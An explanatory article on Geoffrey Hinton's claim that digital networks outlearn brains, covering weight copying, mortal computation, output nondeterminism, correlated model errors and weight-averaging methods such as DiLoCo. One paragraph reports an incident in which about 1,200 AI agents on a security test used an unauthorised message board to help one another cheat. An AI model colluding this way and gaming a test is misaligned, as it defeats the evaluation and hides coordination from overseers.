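# Digital neural networks and biological brains: do their differences favour the machine?

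## Hinton's argument and the ideas it rests on

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers. Brains learn by changing the strengths of connections between neurons, and the first designers of artificial networks took the idea from them. Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist, was one of the researchers who introduced backpropagation, the method used to train nearly all of today's networks. He shared the 2018 Turing Award and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks. For most of his career he thought the brain was the better learner, but since 2023 he has argued the opposite. He says networks on digital computers have advantages that brains lack, chiefly that many identical copies of one network can learn at the same time and pool the results.

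### Artificial networks and brains

An artificial network consists of simple units. Each unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and passes on an output that depends on the total. For inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the output is

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where b is an adjustable constant and f is a non-linear function. One common choice of f leaves positive totals as they are and turns negative ones into zero. Without some such bend, many layers of units could compute nothing that a single layer could not. A weight, also known as a parameter, sets how strongly one unit affects another and whether it pushes the other's output up or down. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have hundreds of billions of weights or more. They read and write text in tokens, each a word or a piece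 of a word.

Nobody sets those weights by hand. In ordinary software, a programmer works out a solution and spells out every step. Hinton said in a November 2026 interview with the American programme *Firing Line* that the programmers of a neural network write only the instructions for learning from data, and that they do not really know what knowledge the network then extracts. The interview appears in Chinese translation in 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026).

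Training usually starts from random weights. The training program gives the network an example, such as a passage of text with the next token hidden, and measures how far the network's prediction is from the right answer. It then computes the gradient, a list of how fast the error would change as each weight changes. If raising a weight by 0.01 would raise the error by 0.02, its entry in the gradient is 2, and the program lowers the weight a little. Over many examples, these small corrections add up to a skill. Backpropagation uses the chain rule from calculus to pass errors backwards through the network and compute the whole gradient in one sweep, whereas testing the weights one at a time would take a separate run of the network for each.

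Developers normally freeze a network's weights when training ends, so during use only the activity of its units changes from one input to the next.

A neuron, the brain's counterpart of a unit, is a cell that gathers electrical signals from other neurons. When its voltage crosses a threshold, it fires a spike, a pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second that travels down a long fibre to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. At each synapse, the spike releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. The strength of this effect depends on the physical state of the synapse, which learning alters, so researchers usually treat the synapse as the counterpart of a weight.

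The match is loose, because a brain never stops training and its synapses change at many speeds. In Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a podcast interview, Hinton gave the example of someone who hears the unexpected word "cucumber" and is better at picking the same word out of noise five minutes later. He attributes this to temporary changes in synapses, which have no equivalent in most artificial networks.

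### Digital and analog hardware

A digital circuit treats one range of voltages as 0 and another as 1. Voltages differ slightly between any two chips, but these differences don't affect the result because each signal counts only as a 0 or a 1, so the same program does the same thing on both. This reliability takes energy and precise manufacturing.

Analog hardware computes with physical quantities such as voltage and current. A weight can be a component's conductance, which is how easily it lets current through. When a voltage is applied to the component, the current that flows equals the voltage multiplied by the conductance. When several components are joined to one wire, their currents add. The circuit therefore performs a unit's multiplications and additions with very little power. But no two components have exactly the same conductance, and a network that learns on one chip adapts to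 that chip's particular flaws. The same settings would give different results on another chip.

Hinton calls this mortal computation. What the system has learned works only on the hardware that learned it, and is lost when that hardware fails. He regards the brain as an example. Each person's neurons have their own properties and wiring, and a lifetime of learning has adapted the synapses to them. He told Sana that the weights in his brain "are no good for any other brain".

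### The argument in four steps

Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the abstract of a talk he gave at MIT in November 2023, set out most of the case in two paragraphs. Together with a point from his interviews, it comes to this:

1. Digital systems separate the learned weights from the hardware. Engineers can therefore copy a network exactly, and the network survives the loss of any machine it runs on.
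2. Identical copies can learn from different data and then pool what they have learned by averaging their weight changes.
3. Backpropagation may be a better learning rule than the brain's, since language models know more than any person does and have fewer connections.
4. So digital intelligence is probably the better form, if enough energy is available to run it.

Step 2 depends on step 1 because averaging two networks makes sense only if a given weight has the same function in both, which is true of exact copies but not of two brains. People have to pass on knowledge through language instead. One person produces sentences, and the listener's brain adjusts until it would have produced something similar. Hinton likens this to distillation, in which engineers train one network to reproduce the outputs of another, and he considers it slow and painful compared with averaging.

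Step 3 is a separate claim with weaker support. In the abstract, Hinton wrote only that backpropagation "scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware". That compares it with algorithms engineers have tried on analog devices, not with the brain's own learning rule, which is unknown. Hinton told Sana that he believes the brain obtains gradients somehow, and that how it does so is "a big open question".

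The stronger version, in which backpropagation beats the brain, comes from what Hinton told journalists in the spring of 2023. Hamilton (2023), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter*, reported his reasoning that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person with a small fraction of the brain's connections, so perhaps it had a "much better learning algorithm". By November, however, Hinton was attributing the breadth of chatbots' knowledge to step 2, in which thousands of copies pool what they have learned from thousands of datasets. A network trained on thousands of times more text than a person reads would hold more knowledge even if its learning rule were no better. Hinton's observation still favours step 3 only in that so few weights hold all this knowledge.

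In his abstracts, Hinton treats energy use as a drawback of digital computing. He does not state the condition in step 4 there, but it is implied by the trade-off he describes, in which digital systems can be copied exactly but use more power. Step 4 also goes further than his claim about learning. Hinton thought digital computation was "probably far better" at acquiring knowledge. His further claim that such systems "may soon be much more intelligent than us" was more tentative, and it needs the assumption that a learner which acquires more knowledge also reasons and acts better.

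### How Hinton changed his mind

The difference behind step 1 struck Hinton when he was a student at Cambridge. According to a *New Yorker* profile annotated by the journalist Chip Scanlan, the philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out to him that different thoughts must correspond to different physical arrangements in the brain, whereas a computer's software is independent of its hardware. For decades Hinton did not see this as a reason to prefer the computer. In a June 2026 podcast quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he said he had "always believed" that making AI systems work more like brains would make them smarter.

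His last project at Google followed from that belief. He told Sana that he spent a couple of years looking for a way to run large language models on analog hardware, using about 30 watts, as a brain does, instead of a megawatt. He never made it work, but the attempt made him consider what an analog system would lack, and he came to appreciate that digital networks can share their weights.

Hinton's view changed in early 2023. In an interview posted on YouTube on 25 March, described in Art Dog Istanbul's *We Do Need to Talk!*, he was already contrasting a biological route to AI with a digital one. The performance of new models also influenced him. PaLM, a Google language model, explained why a joke he had just invented was funny, something he had been telling people was a long way off. He cut his estimate of the time until AI would surpass people from 30–50 years to 5–20 years. In early May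 he announced that he was leaving Google and, as Hamilton reported, told *MIT Technology Review* that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether these systems would become more intelligent than people.

Hinton's reasons were therefore of two kinds. PaLM's success with a joke was evidence of what networks could already do, and it would have been equally strong evidence if the model had been impossible to copy. The argument from copying is about how fast such systems can keep learning, and it would also apply to much weaker models.

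### How the wording has changed

On 25 May 2023 Hinton gave a lecture in Cambridge entitled "Two Paths to Intelligence". Its abstract, in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), is an early written form of the argument. The MIT abstract of that November has the same structure and much of the same text, but Hinton added numbers, writing of "thousands" of identical agents that let chatbots learn "thousands of times more than any one person". He also added the word "immortal" for a digital model, though he had been using the idea in talks since the spring. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that Hinton told a conference in early May that people had worked out how to build immortal beings, but that the immortality was "not for us".

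He reused the MIT title for later lectures, including the University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* in February 2024 and the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* on 2 June 2025. By the Bristol lecture, he was making the argument more briefly and confidently. According to the abstract, language models understand language in much the same way as people do, "but because they are digital, they have two huge advantages over us". One is immortality, because a network can survive the destruction of all its hardware if its connection strengths are stored somewhere. The other is sharing by averaging, which is millions of times more efficient than human communication by the abstract's estimate. This version of the argument does not count backpropagation as an advantage and leaves out energy use. It keeps only steps 1 and 2, which rest on how digital computers work and need no theory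 of how brains learn.

In the abstract for Bristol, copies average their weights, whereas in the earlier abstracts they average their weight changes. The two methods are equivalent if all the copies start from the same weights, because the mean of the new weights then equals the old weights plus the mean change.

In June 2026 Hinton explained the mechanism again in an interview on the Big Technology podcast. *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* (Kantrowitz, 2026) presented the interview mainly for his separate claim that AI systems are already conscious. In a passage quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he said that each copy works out how to change its weights to absorb the data it has seen, and then all the copies change their weights by "the average of what everybody wants". Copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits.

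Hinton describes the same mechanism in all these versions, but his estimate of its effect has changed. In the spring of 2023, he said in one interview that models know "hundreds of times more" than a person and, according to Brown's report, a thousand times as much. He later raised the figure to thousands. None of the abstracts gives a measurement to support it, so it is best read as a rough impression of how broad a chatbot's knowledge is.

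### Five senses of "better"

Whether digital systems learn "better" than brains depends on what one counts. Five measures matter for the comparison:

- per example seen: how much skill a learner gains from each sentence, image or attempt, also known as sample efficiency;
- per joule: how much it learns for the energy it uses;
- per hour: how much it learns in a given time, on however many machines;
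- per copy made: how cheaply one trained learner yields another with the same skills;
- final ability: how good the learner is in the end, whatever that took.

If one copy of a network reads a million documents in a day, a thousand copies on a thousand machines can read a billion and average their weight changes. The network may then learn up to a thousand times as much per hour, but it also uses a thousand times as much energy, so it learns no more per joule or per document. Its final ability improves only if the additional documents contain something that the first million did not. Copying the finished network takes only a file transfer, while teaching a person the same things would take years of schooling.

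Hinton's own examples fall under different measures. Brown reported that at the May 2023 conference Hinton compared AI to a doctor who has seen 100 million patients and so notices trends that a doctor with a thousand patients would miss. This comparison concerns final ability, and it would hold even if the first doctor learned far less from each patient. Hamilton reported that Hinton answered the old objection that networks need enormous amounts of data and energy by saying that GPT-4 picks up new things quickly once trained, much as a professional physicist absorbs a new result faster than a school pupil does. This answer concerns learning per example after training, and the examples and energy used in training still count against the machine. By the figures Hinton gave for his analog project, a brain could learn ten thousand times less per hour than a megawatt system and still learn more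 per joule.

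## Exact copies: how they are made, how many can run, and the mistakes they share

A trained network is cheap to copy because everything it has learned is a long list of numbers.

### Weight files

When training ends, the weights are in the memory of the chips that did the training. A program writes them to disk as a set of arrays, each named for the part of the network it belongs to. A short second file describes the network's layout, such as the number of layers and the function f the units use. Another file lists the tokens the model can read and write.

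Weights commonly take two bytes each, so a network with a trillion of them takes up about two terabytes and fits on one large disk. Over a link that carries 100 billion bits a second, the file reaches another data centre in under three minutes. A program there builds an empty network from the layout, fills in the weights and starts running it. Engineers can check that the file arrived unchanged by computing a hash of it at both ends, a short number that would almost certainly differ if a single bit had flipped.

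Copying a network works the same way whatever the network has learned. Its file takes just as long to send whether it holds random numbers or a good knowledge of French law.

### Why this does not work for a brain

To copy a person's knowledge in the same way, someone would first have to read the strength of every synapse, which no instrument can do. Bae, Baptiste and colleagues (2025) came closer than most in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, which maps about a cubic millimetre of one mouse's visual cortex. They recorded some 75,000 of the mouse's neurons while it watched video clips, using a fluorescent protein that brightens as calcium enters a firing neuron. After the mouse died, they cut the tissue into nearly 28,000 slices, each about 40 nanometres thick, and photographed them with five electron microscopes over about six months.

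Software then traced the cells through two petabytes of images and detected 524 million synapses. From samples checked by hand, the team estimated that it had missed about 11% of the real synapses and that about 4% of its detections were false. Tracing axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output, was harder. By September 2024, people had corrected the axons of 1,433 of the roughly 84,000 neurons that the software had separated from their neighbours.

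The result is a map of which neurons touch which, with the shapes of the cells and a blurred record of when many of them were active. It includes no electrical measurements of the synapses, so it does not show how much a spike in one neuron shifted the voltage of the next. The images show the size of each synapse, and larger synapses tend to be stronger, but size is only an indirect measure of strength. A picture of dead tissue can also hardly capture the temporary changes that Hinton described in his "cucumber" example.

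A human brain has more than a million times the volume of this sample. Five microscopes working at the same pace would need over half a million years to photograph it. More and faster microscopes would shorten that time enormously, but a method that slices dead tissue would still destroy the original.

Even a complete list of one brain's connection strengths would be of no use to another brain, because two human brains do not match neuron for neuron. The strengths would be useful only with the full wiring diagram and the electrical properties of every cell. Someone who had all of that could perhaps build a replacement for the first brain, but still could not add its knowledge to the second.

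### Mortal and immortal computation

In a 2022 paper on a learning method that avoids backpropagation, Hinton introduced the idea of mortal computation, meaning computation that is lost when its hardware is lost. Kleiner's *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) defines the idea formally and uses the definition in an argument about consciousness.

Kleiner starts from a processor's instruction set, the fixed list of operations it guarantees to perform, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory. Manufacturers can build the circuits in different ways as long as each operation gives the right result, so the same program can run on many machines. Kleiner then calls a computation immortal if one can assemble it from some class of reference computations by carrying them out in some order and feeding the results of some into others. All other computations are mortal.

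Taken literally, this would make every computation immortal, because any computation could serve as its own reference. Kleiner also requires, in the surrounding text, that a whole class of hardware implement the reference computations, which prevents this. A trained language model easily meets that condition because it consists of multiplications, additions and a few standard functions that any general-purpose chip can perform. A brain fails it if the operations its neurons perform on their inputs match no standard set.

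Whether a brain could ever be copied depends on how one reads Hinton, and Kleiner offers two readings. On the "epistemic" reading, a mortal computation is an ordinary one whose details no outside programmer fully knows, so the brain's mortality is a limit on measurement that a good enough scan could end. On the "ontic" reading, the hardware does something a conventional computer cannot, so even a perfect scan might not be enough. Hinton's comparison with digital systems does not depend on which reading is right, because it requires only that nobody can copy a brain now or is likely to soon.

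Calling digital networks "immortal" overstates their durability. Hinton made immortality conditional on storing the connection strengths, or weights, and that takes continuing work. Disks fail after some years, so someone has to keep several copies, move them to new disks, pay for the storage, and maintain chips and software that can use the file. The leading companies keep the weights of their strongest models secret, so each of those models lasts only as long as one company chooses to keep it. A model that anyone can download is safer because many people can keep copies.

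### Same weights, different outputs

Exact copies do not always behave alike. Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the total even when every step follows the format's rules. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, illustrate this with the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half of that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 then rounds back to 1 again.

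The order of summation varies mainly because companies process many users' requests together in batches. Fast software for these chips sets the order to suit the shape of the calculation, which depends on the size of the batch (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, 2026). The answer to one person's question can therefore depend on how many other people are asking something at that moment. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that identifies this changing load as the primary reason nearly all language-model services give varying outputs.

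The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can decide which one the model writes. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The researchers had set the model to always write the most likely token, so the two answers diverged at that word, and the model generated the rest of each answer from different preceding text.

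They ran four small open models on 12 set-ups that differed in the type of chip, the number of chips and the batch size. For one model that reasons at length before answering, accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups, or roughly three of the competition's 30 questions. On a 500-question test, it was about 1 point. When they switched to 32-bit arithmetic, the variation disappeared on the competition and fell to about a tenth of a point on the longer test. Software can also fix the order of additions. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes systems with specially written code that produce bit-for-bit identical outputs whatever the batch.

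Operators can therefore make copies behave identically if they accept slower or more expensive computing. Many want variety instead, so they let the program draw each token at random according to its probability. Neither kind of variation weakens Hinton's argument about pooling, because averaging requires copies to have the same weights, not to give the same answers.

### How many copies can run

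After training a model, a developer still has the cluster of chips that trained it and can use those chips to run copies. A short calculation gives an upper limit on the number of copies.

Let N be the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training data. To process one token, the network uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, which makes about 2N operations. Training also passes errors backwards, and that costs roughly twice as much again, so each training token takes about 6N operations and the whole of training takes about 6ND. If training lasts T seconds, the cluster performs 6ND/T operations a second. Writing a token with the finished model takes only the 2N, so the same cluster can write

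(6ND / T) ÷ 2N = 3D / T tokens per second.

The number of copies that the training cluster can run does not depend on the model's size. A larger model needs a larger cluster to finish training in the same time, and the larger cluster can then run just as many copies.

Suppose D is 20 trillion tokens and T is 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Then 3D/T is about 7 million tokens a second. At 10 tokens a second for each copy, roughly twice as fast as people read, the cluster could run about 700,000 copies. Each conversation counts as a running copy, and one set of weights loaded in memory can serve hundreds of conversations at the same time, each with its own text, so the cluster would need far fewer than 700,000 sets.

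The real number would be smaller, because the calculation assumes that chips work as efficiently when they generate text as when they train. During training, the whole text is known in advance, so a chip can apply each weight it fetches from memory to thousands of tokens. During generation, each token depends on the ones before it, so a conversation's tokens must be produced one at a time. A model with 70 billion weights of two bytes each takes up 140 billion bytes. For a single conversation, hardware that can read 3 trillion bytes and perform 1,000 trillion operations a second must read all the weights for each token, which limits it to about 21 tokens a second, although its arithmetic circuits could handle 7,000.

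Serving about 330 conversations at once would use the circuits fully, because each reading of the weights would then produce a token for every conversation. But each conversation needs its own memory for intermediate results from the text so far, and long texts fill that memory quickly. The network must also compare each new token with the earlier ones, which takes operations that the figure of 2N doesn't include.

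The ceiling applies to one training cluster under these assumptions. A company may own many more chips than it used for one training run, and it can store the weights in a coarser format to make each copy cheaper to run. Even a tenth of the ceiling would be 70,000 copies, all available as soon as training ends.

### How fast each copy works

Few neurons fire more than a few hundred times a second, and most in the cortex fire far less often. Signals travel at about 100 metres a second along the fastest nerve fibres and about one metre a second along the thinnest. The circuits in a chip switch billions of times a second, and signals cross the chip at a large fraction of the speed of light. By these figures, the chip is at least a million times faster.

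Language models produce language faster than people do, but nowhere near a million times faster. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a team of about 10,000 AI agents wrote about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. Each agent was a running copy of a model that worked through a task by itself and could use tools, such as a program that runs code. Together they wrote some 410,000 tokens a second, or very roughly 41 per agent. A person speaking at 150 words a minute produces the equivalent of about three tokens a second, so each agent wrote perhaps 12 times as fast as people talk.

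Most of the hardware's advantage disappears because all the neurons in a brain can operate at once, while a chip must do much of its work in sequence. A chip has far fewer circuits than a large model has weights, so it must reuse the same circuits, fetching new weights each time. It must also finish one layer before starting the next. Operators can make each copy faster by serving fewer conversations together, but then the cluster produces fewer tokens in total.

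Tokens per second is also a poor measure of thinking. A model may write several pages of reasoning to reach a step that a mathematician sees immediately, or it may answer at once where a person would have to look something up. The machine's advantage is much larger in reading than in writing, because a model can process all the tokens of a document in parallel.

### What large teams of copies have done

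OpenAI's 10,000 agents were working on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They were trying to settle whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, a Millennium Prize Problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. OpenAI's staff gave some groups of agents the versions of the problem that required proving this never happens, and gave other groups the versions that required proving it can. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents over from other problems and gave them that solution to build on. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect each group's most useful ideas for new prompts.

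About 88 hours after the start, one group had a proof that infinite speeds can occur when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), this check gave mathematicians confidence that the result is correct.

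The agents were cheap to copy but expensive to run. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that company executives put the cost at "millions of dollars". Willison (2026) calculated in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote on all the problems they tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. The 130 billion tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million at that price.

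The agents also had some outside help. OpenAI began the project after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved, and later traced the rumours to work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. The company says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before it was released. It cannot rule out that anonymised data from the two men's use of its products improved its models, but considers this unlikely.

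During the project the agents communicated only by text. They sent 2.7 million messages, about 270 each, or three an hour. They wrote about 48,000 tokens for every message sent, so most of their reasoning was never shared. Copies pool what they learn through their weights only during training, so at work they depend on language, as people do, and each has to decide what to tell the others.

Copies of a model can organise themselves quickly. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises a study by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, of an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately on a security test shared an unauthorised message board and used it to help one another cheat. More than 50 had posted within a few hours of the first message. Most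 of the activity came from a single internal model, which may help to explain why so many agents joined in, since an argument that persuades one copy is likely to persuade others.

### Shared mistakes

If copies of one model treated the 100 million patients in Hinton's comparison with a doctor, they would apply any mistaken rule in their weights to every patient. Human doctors also make mistakes, but they don't all make the same ones.

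Statisticians have a formula for how much this matters when many advisers answer the same question. Suppose that k advisers each give an estimate, that their errors are equally large on average, and that any two advisers' errors have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that their errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they always err together. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance of the error, a measure of its typical size, by n. Averaging the k correlated estimates divides it by only

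k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

so this is the number of independent opinions that the k advisers are worth. For 10,000 advisers and a correlation of 0.2, it is 10,000 / (1 + 9,999 × 0.2), or about 5. The first ten advisers already provide 3.6 of those five, and the first hundred provide 4.8. However many more join, the total can never exceed 1/ρ.

A correlation of 0.2 between errors is low for language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether the first implied or contradicted the second. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had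 been independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that a majority vote of nine independent models with the same individual accuracies would have been right about 94% of the time.

People also make correlated errors. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent opinions, about twice the figure for the nine models. But this comparison favours people, because the majority of those same annotators decided what counted as an error. Where the models agreed with one another against the majority, they may have shared either a misunderstanding or a defensible reading of an ambiguous sentence.

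Models still make the same mistakes on questions with clearer answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models and found substantial agreement on wrong answers. The agreement was stronger between more accurate models, so improving accuracy may not solve the problem. On a multiple-choice test in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

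Models also resemble one another when there is no right answer. Kohli cites *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues, which found that both related models and models from different makers gave strikingly similar responses to open-ended requests.

None of these studies compared exact copies, whose errors should be at least as strongly correlated as those of similar models. The nearest evidence is from *SynthAVE* (2026), which presents a method for labelling products in online shops and tested 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges of the labels. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family of models and 0.34 between judges from different families. The table shows how many independent opinions the formula gives at the correlations mentioned so far.

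| Correlation of errors | 10 advisers | 100 advisers | 10,000 advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (the example above) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.39 (nine models, Kohli) | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 0.53 (same family, *SynthAVE*) | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Using models from different families to reduce shared mistakes can bring only a small gain. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) examined 15 open models by reading judgements of true and false claims from their internal activity. With one reading method, errors had a correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. Yet two models from the same family both accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for two from different families. With another method, mixing families made the result slightly worse.

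How often two models make the same mistake depends on each model's error rate as well as on the correlation between their errors. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, they will both accept 4% of them by chance. A correlation of 0.26 raises that to 8.2%, and one of 0.36 to 9.8%. Replacing one of the models with a less accurate one from another family could easily cancel the difference.

### Varied prompts and mechanical checks

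The formula describes advisers who all answer the same question. A team of agents can instead divide a task into parts or try different methods, and then the benefit of more copies does not come from averaging opinions. For example, OpenAI asked some groups to prove a statement and others to prove its opposite.

For judging, different prompts help less. *SynthAVE* found that a new prompt added little compared with a new family of models. Kohli varied the question's wording, the order of the possible answers and the amount of randomness, and the nine models were still equivalent to only about 2.2 independent opinions. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the number fell to 1.9. But all nine models received the same prompt in each of Kohli's trials, so the trials do not show what would happen if each model had a different one.

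Mechanical checking goes further by removing the need for a vote. The proof checker Lean rejects a faulty proof even if 10,000 agents accept it. With such a checker, a team succeeds if a single member finds the answer. If each attempt has an independent one in a thousand chance of success, the chance that at least one of 10,000 succeeds is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. Correlation still lowers this chance, since copies that all overlook the same necessary idea will all fail. But they then return no proof, which is much less dangerous than a false proof that everybody accepts.

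No program can check a legal opinion as Lean checks a proof, but the test on Colombian law shows how much a reliable checker could help. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, about six points below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so someone who could always recognise a right answer would have scored nearly eight points above the best model.

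Some of the errors that models share about ordinary claims can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both sentences, they share at least one error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted, depending on the set of questions. In the remaining cases, both models accepted the false sentence and rejected the true one, which the test cannot distinguish from a correct answer.

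Formal proof has a similar gap. Lean verifies that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but not that the statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind. If copies of one model translate the problem and other copies review the translation, they may all misread the problem in the same way, so people still have to compare the translation with the original.

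## Pooling what copies learn by averaging

During training, copies of a network can share their weight changes, so each copy benefits from text that only the others were trained on.

### One shared update

The standard method, data-parallel training, repeats four steps:

1. K copies of the network start with the same weights.
2. Each copy reads its own share of the text and computes a gradient from it.
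3. The machines exchange the gradients and take their mean.
4. Every copy changes its weights by the mean gradient multiplied by a small step size.

Suppose a weight is 1.0 in two copies. One copy's gradient for it is 0.4, the other's is 0.2, and the step size is 0.1. The mean gradient is 0.3, so both copies lower the weight by 0.03, to 0.97, and start the next round identical.

With equal shares, the mean is exactly the gradient that one copy would have computed from all the text. Let there be n passages, with gᵢ the gradient from passage i, and let each copy read m = n/K of them. Then

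(1/K) × Σ over copies of [(1/m) × Σ of that copy's gᵢ] = (1/n) × Σ of all gᵢ,

because K times m is n. If the shares are unequal, the program has to give each copy a weighting in proportion to what it read. Apart from rounding, K copies that average after every step are therefore one learner that reads K times as much before each update.

### Why the copies need a shared starting point

Averaging two networks can also destroy what they have learned. Consider a tiny network with one input and two units. Each unit multiplies the input by its weight, passes on a positive result and turns a negative one into zero. The network's output is the sum of the two units. If the weights are (+1, −1), an input of 3 gives 3 + 0 and an input of −3 gives 0 + 3, so the network computes the size of a number regardless of its sign. A network with weights (−1, +1) does the same with the units' roles swapped.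 Averaging the two networks gives weights of (0, 0), so the output is always zero.

Networks that start from different random weights nearly always end up mismatched in this way. A layer of ten units can hold the same ten features in 3,628,800 different orders, and large models have thousands of units per layer. Training doesn't favour any one order, because they all work equally well as long as each unit keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights.

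The starting weights largely determine which unit takes on which role. A unit that happens to respond slightly to some feature at the start tends to respond to it more strongly as training goes on. Copies with the same starting weights therefore tend to develop the same features in the same units, so averaging their weights still works after they have diverged somewhat. Researchers can sometimes make two separately trained networks suitable for averaging by working out which units correspond and reordering one network to match the other, but this doesn't help where the networks have learned different features.

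### Averaging less often

Data-parallel training needs very fast connections, because the copies exchange a number for every weight at every step and none can go on until the exchange is finished. An older method called local SGD lets each copy take several steps by itself before the program averages the weights. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, extended the interval to hundreds of steps. In each round, every copy starts from the shared weights and trains on its own data, and the program then computes the mean change:

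mean change = (1/K) × Σ (copy's new weights − shared old weights).

The program adds this change to the shared weights, along with part of the changes from earlier rounds, so that changes that keep going in the same direction build up. This technique, known as momentum, worked much better than plain averaging.

In the main experiment, Douillard and colleagues first trained a single model with 150 million weights for 24,000 steps. They then trained eight copies of it for another 64,000 steps, pooling the copies' weight changes every 500 steps, and compared the result with other ways of continuing from the same point. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

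| Training after the shared start | Text read | Time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Eight copies, averaging at every step | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| One copy, reading eight times as much before each update | 8× | 8× | 15.30 |
| Eight copies, averaging every 500 steps (DiLoCo) | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One copy, making eight times as many updates | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo cut communication by a factor of 500 and still did better than averaging at every step. Each copy trained on a different kind of text, because a program had sorted the training data into clusters of similar passages. Dividing the text at random instead gave about the same perplexity, 15.08. This is good evidence for Hinton's picture of copies that study different datasets and pool the results. Copies that all started from the same random weights, rather than from a trained model, ended with a perplexity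 only about 0.1 worse.

These models were tiny compared with chatbots, but later work suggests that infrequent averaging harms larger models less. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared DiLoCo, averaging every 30 steps, with standard training on the same total amount of text. With eight copies, DiLoCo's prediction error was 3.9% higher than standard training's for a model with 35 million weights, but only 1.1% higher for one with 2.4 billion. With two copies, the error went from 0.7% higher to 0.1% lower between the same two sizes. At 4 and 10 billion weights, DiLoCo beat standard training with less than a hundredth of the communication. Some of that success didn't come from sharing, since a single copy trained with the same periodic momentum step also did slightly better than standard training at every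 size.

Copies can pool what they learn without waiting for one another. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a team at Google trained eight copies of a model with 5 billion weights on a trillion tokens. A central program collected changes from whichever copies were ready and counted those from copies that had processed more tokens more heavily. The resulting model averaged 69.8% on a set of language tests, versus 70.1% with standard training, and the method used about a hundredth of the bandwidth. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, versus 58% for standard training, because a failure stopped only one copy.

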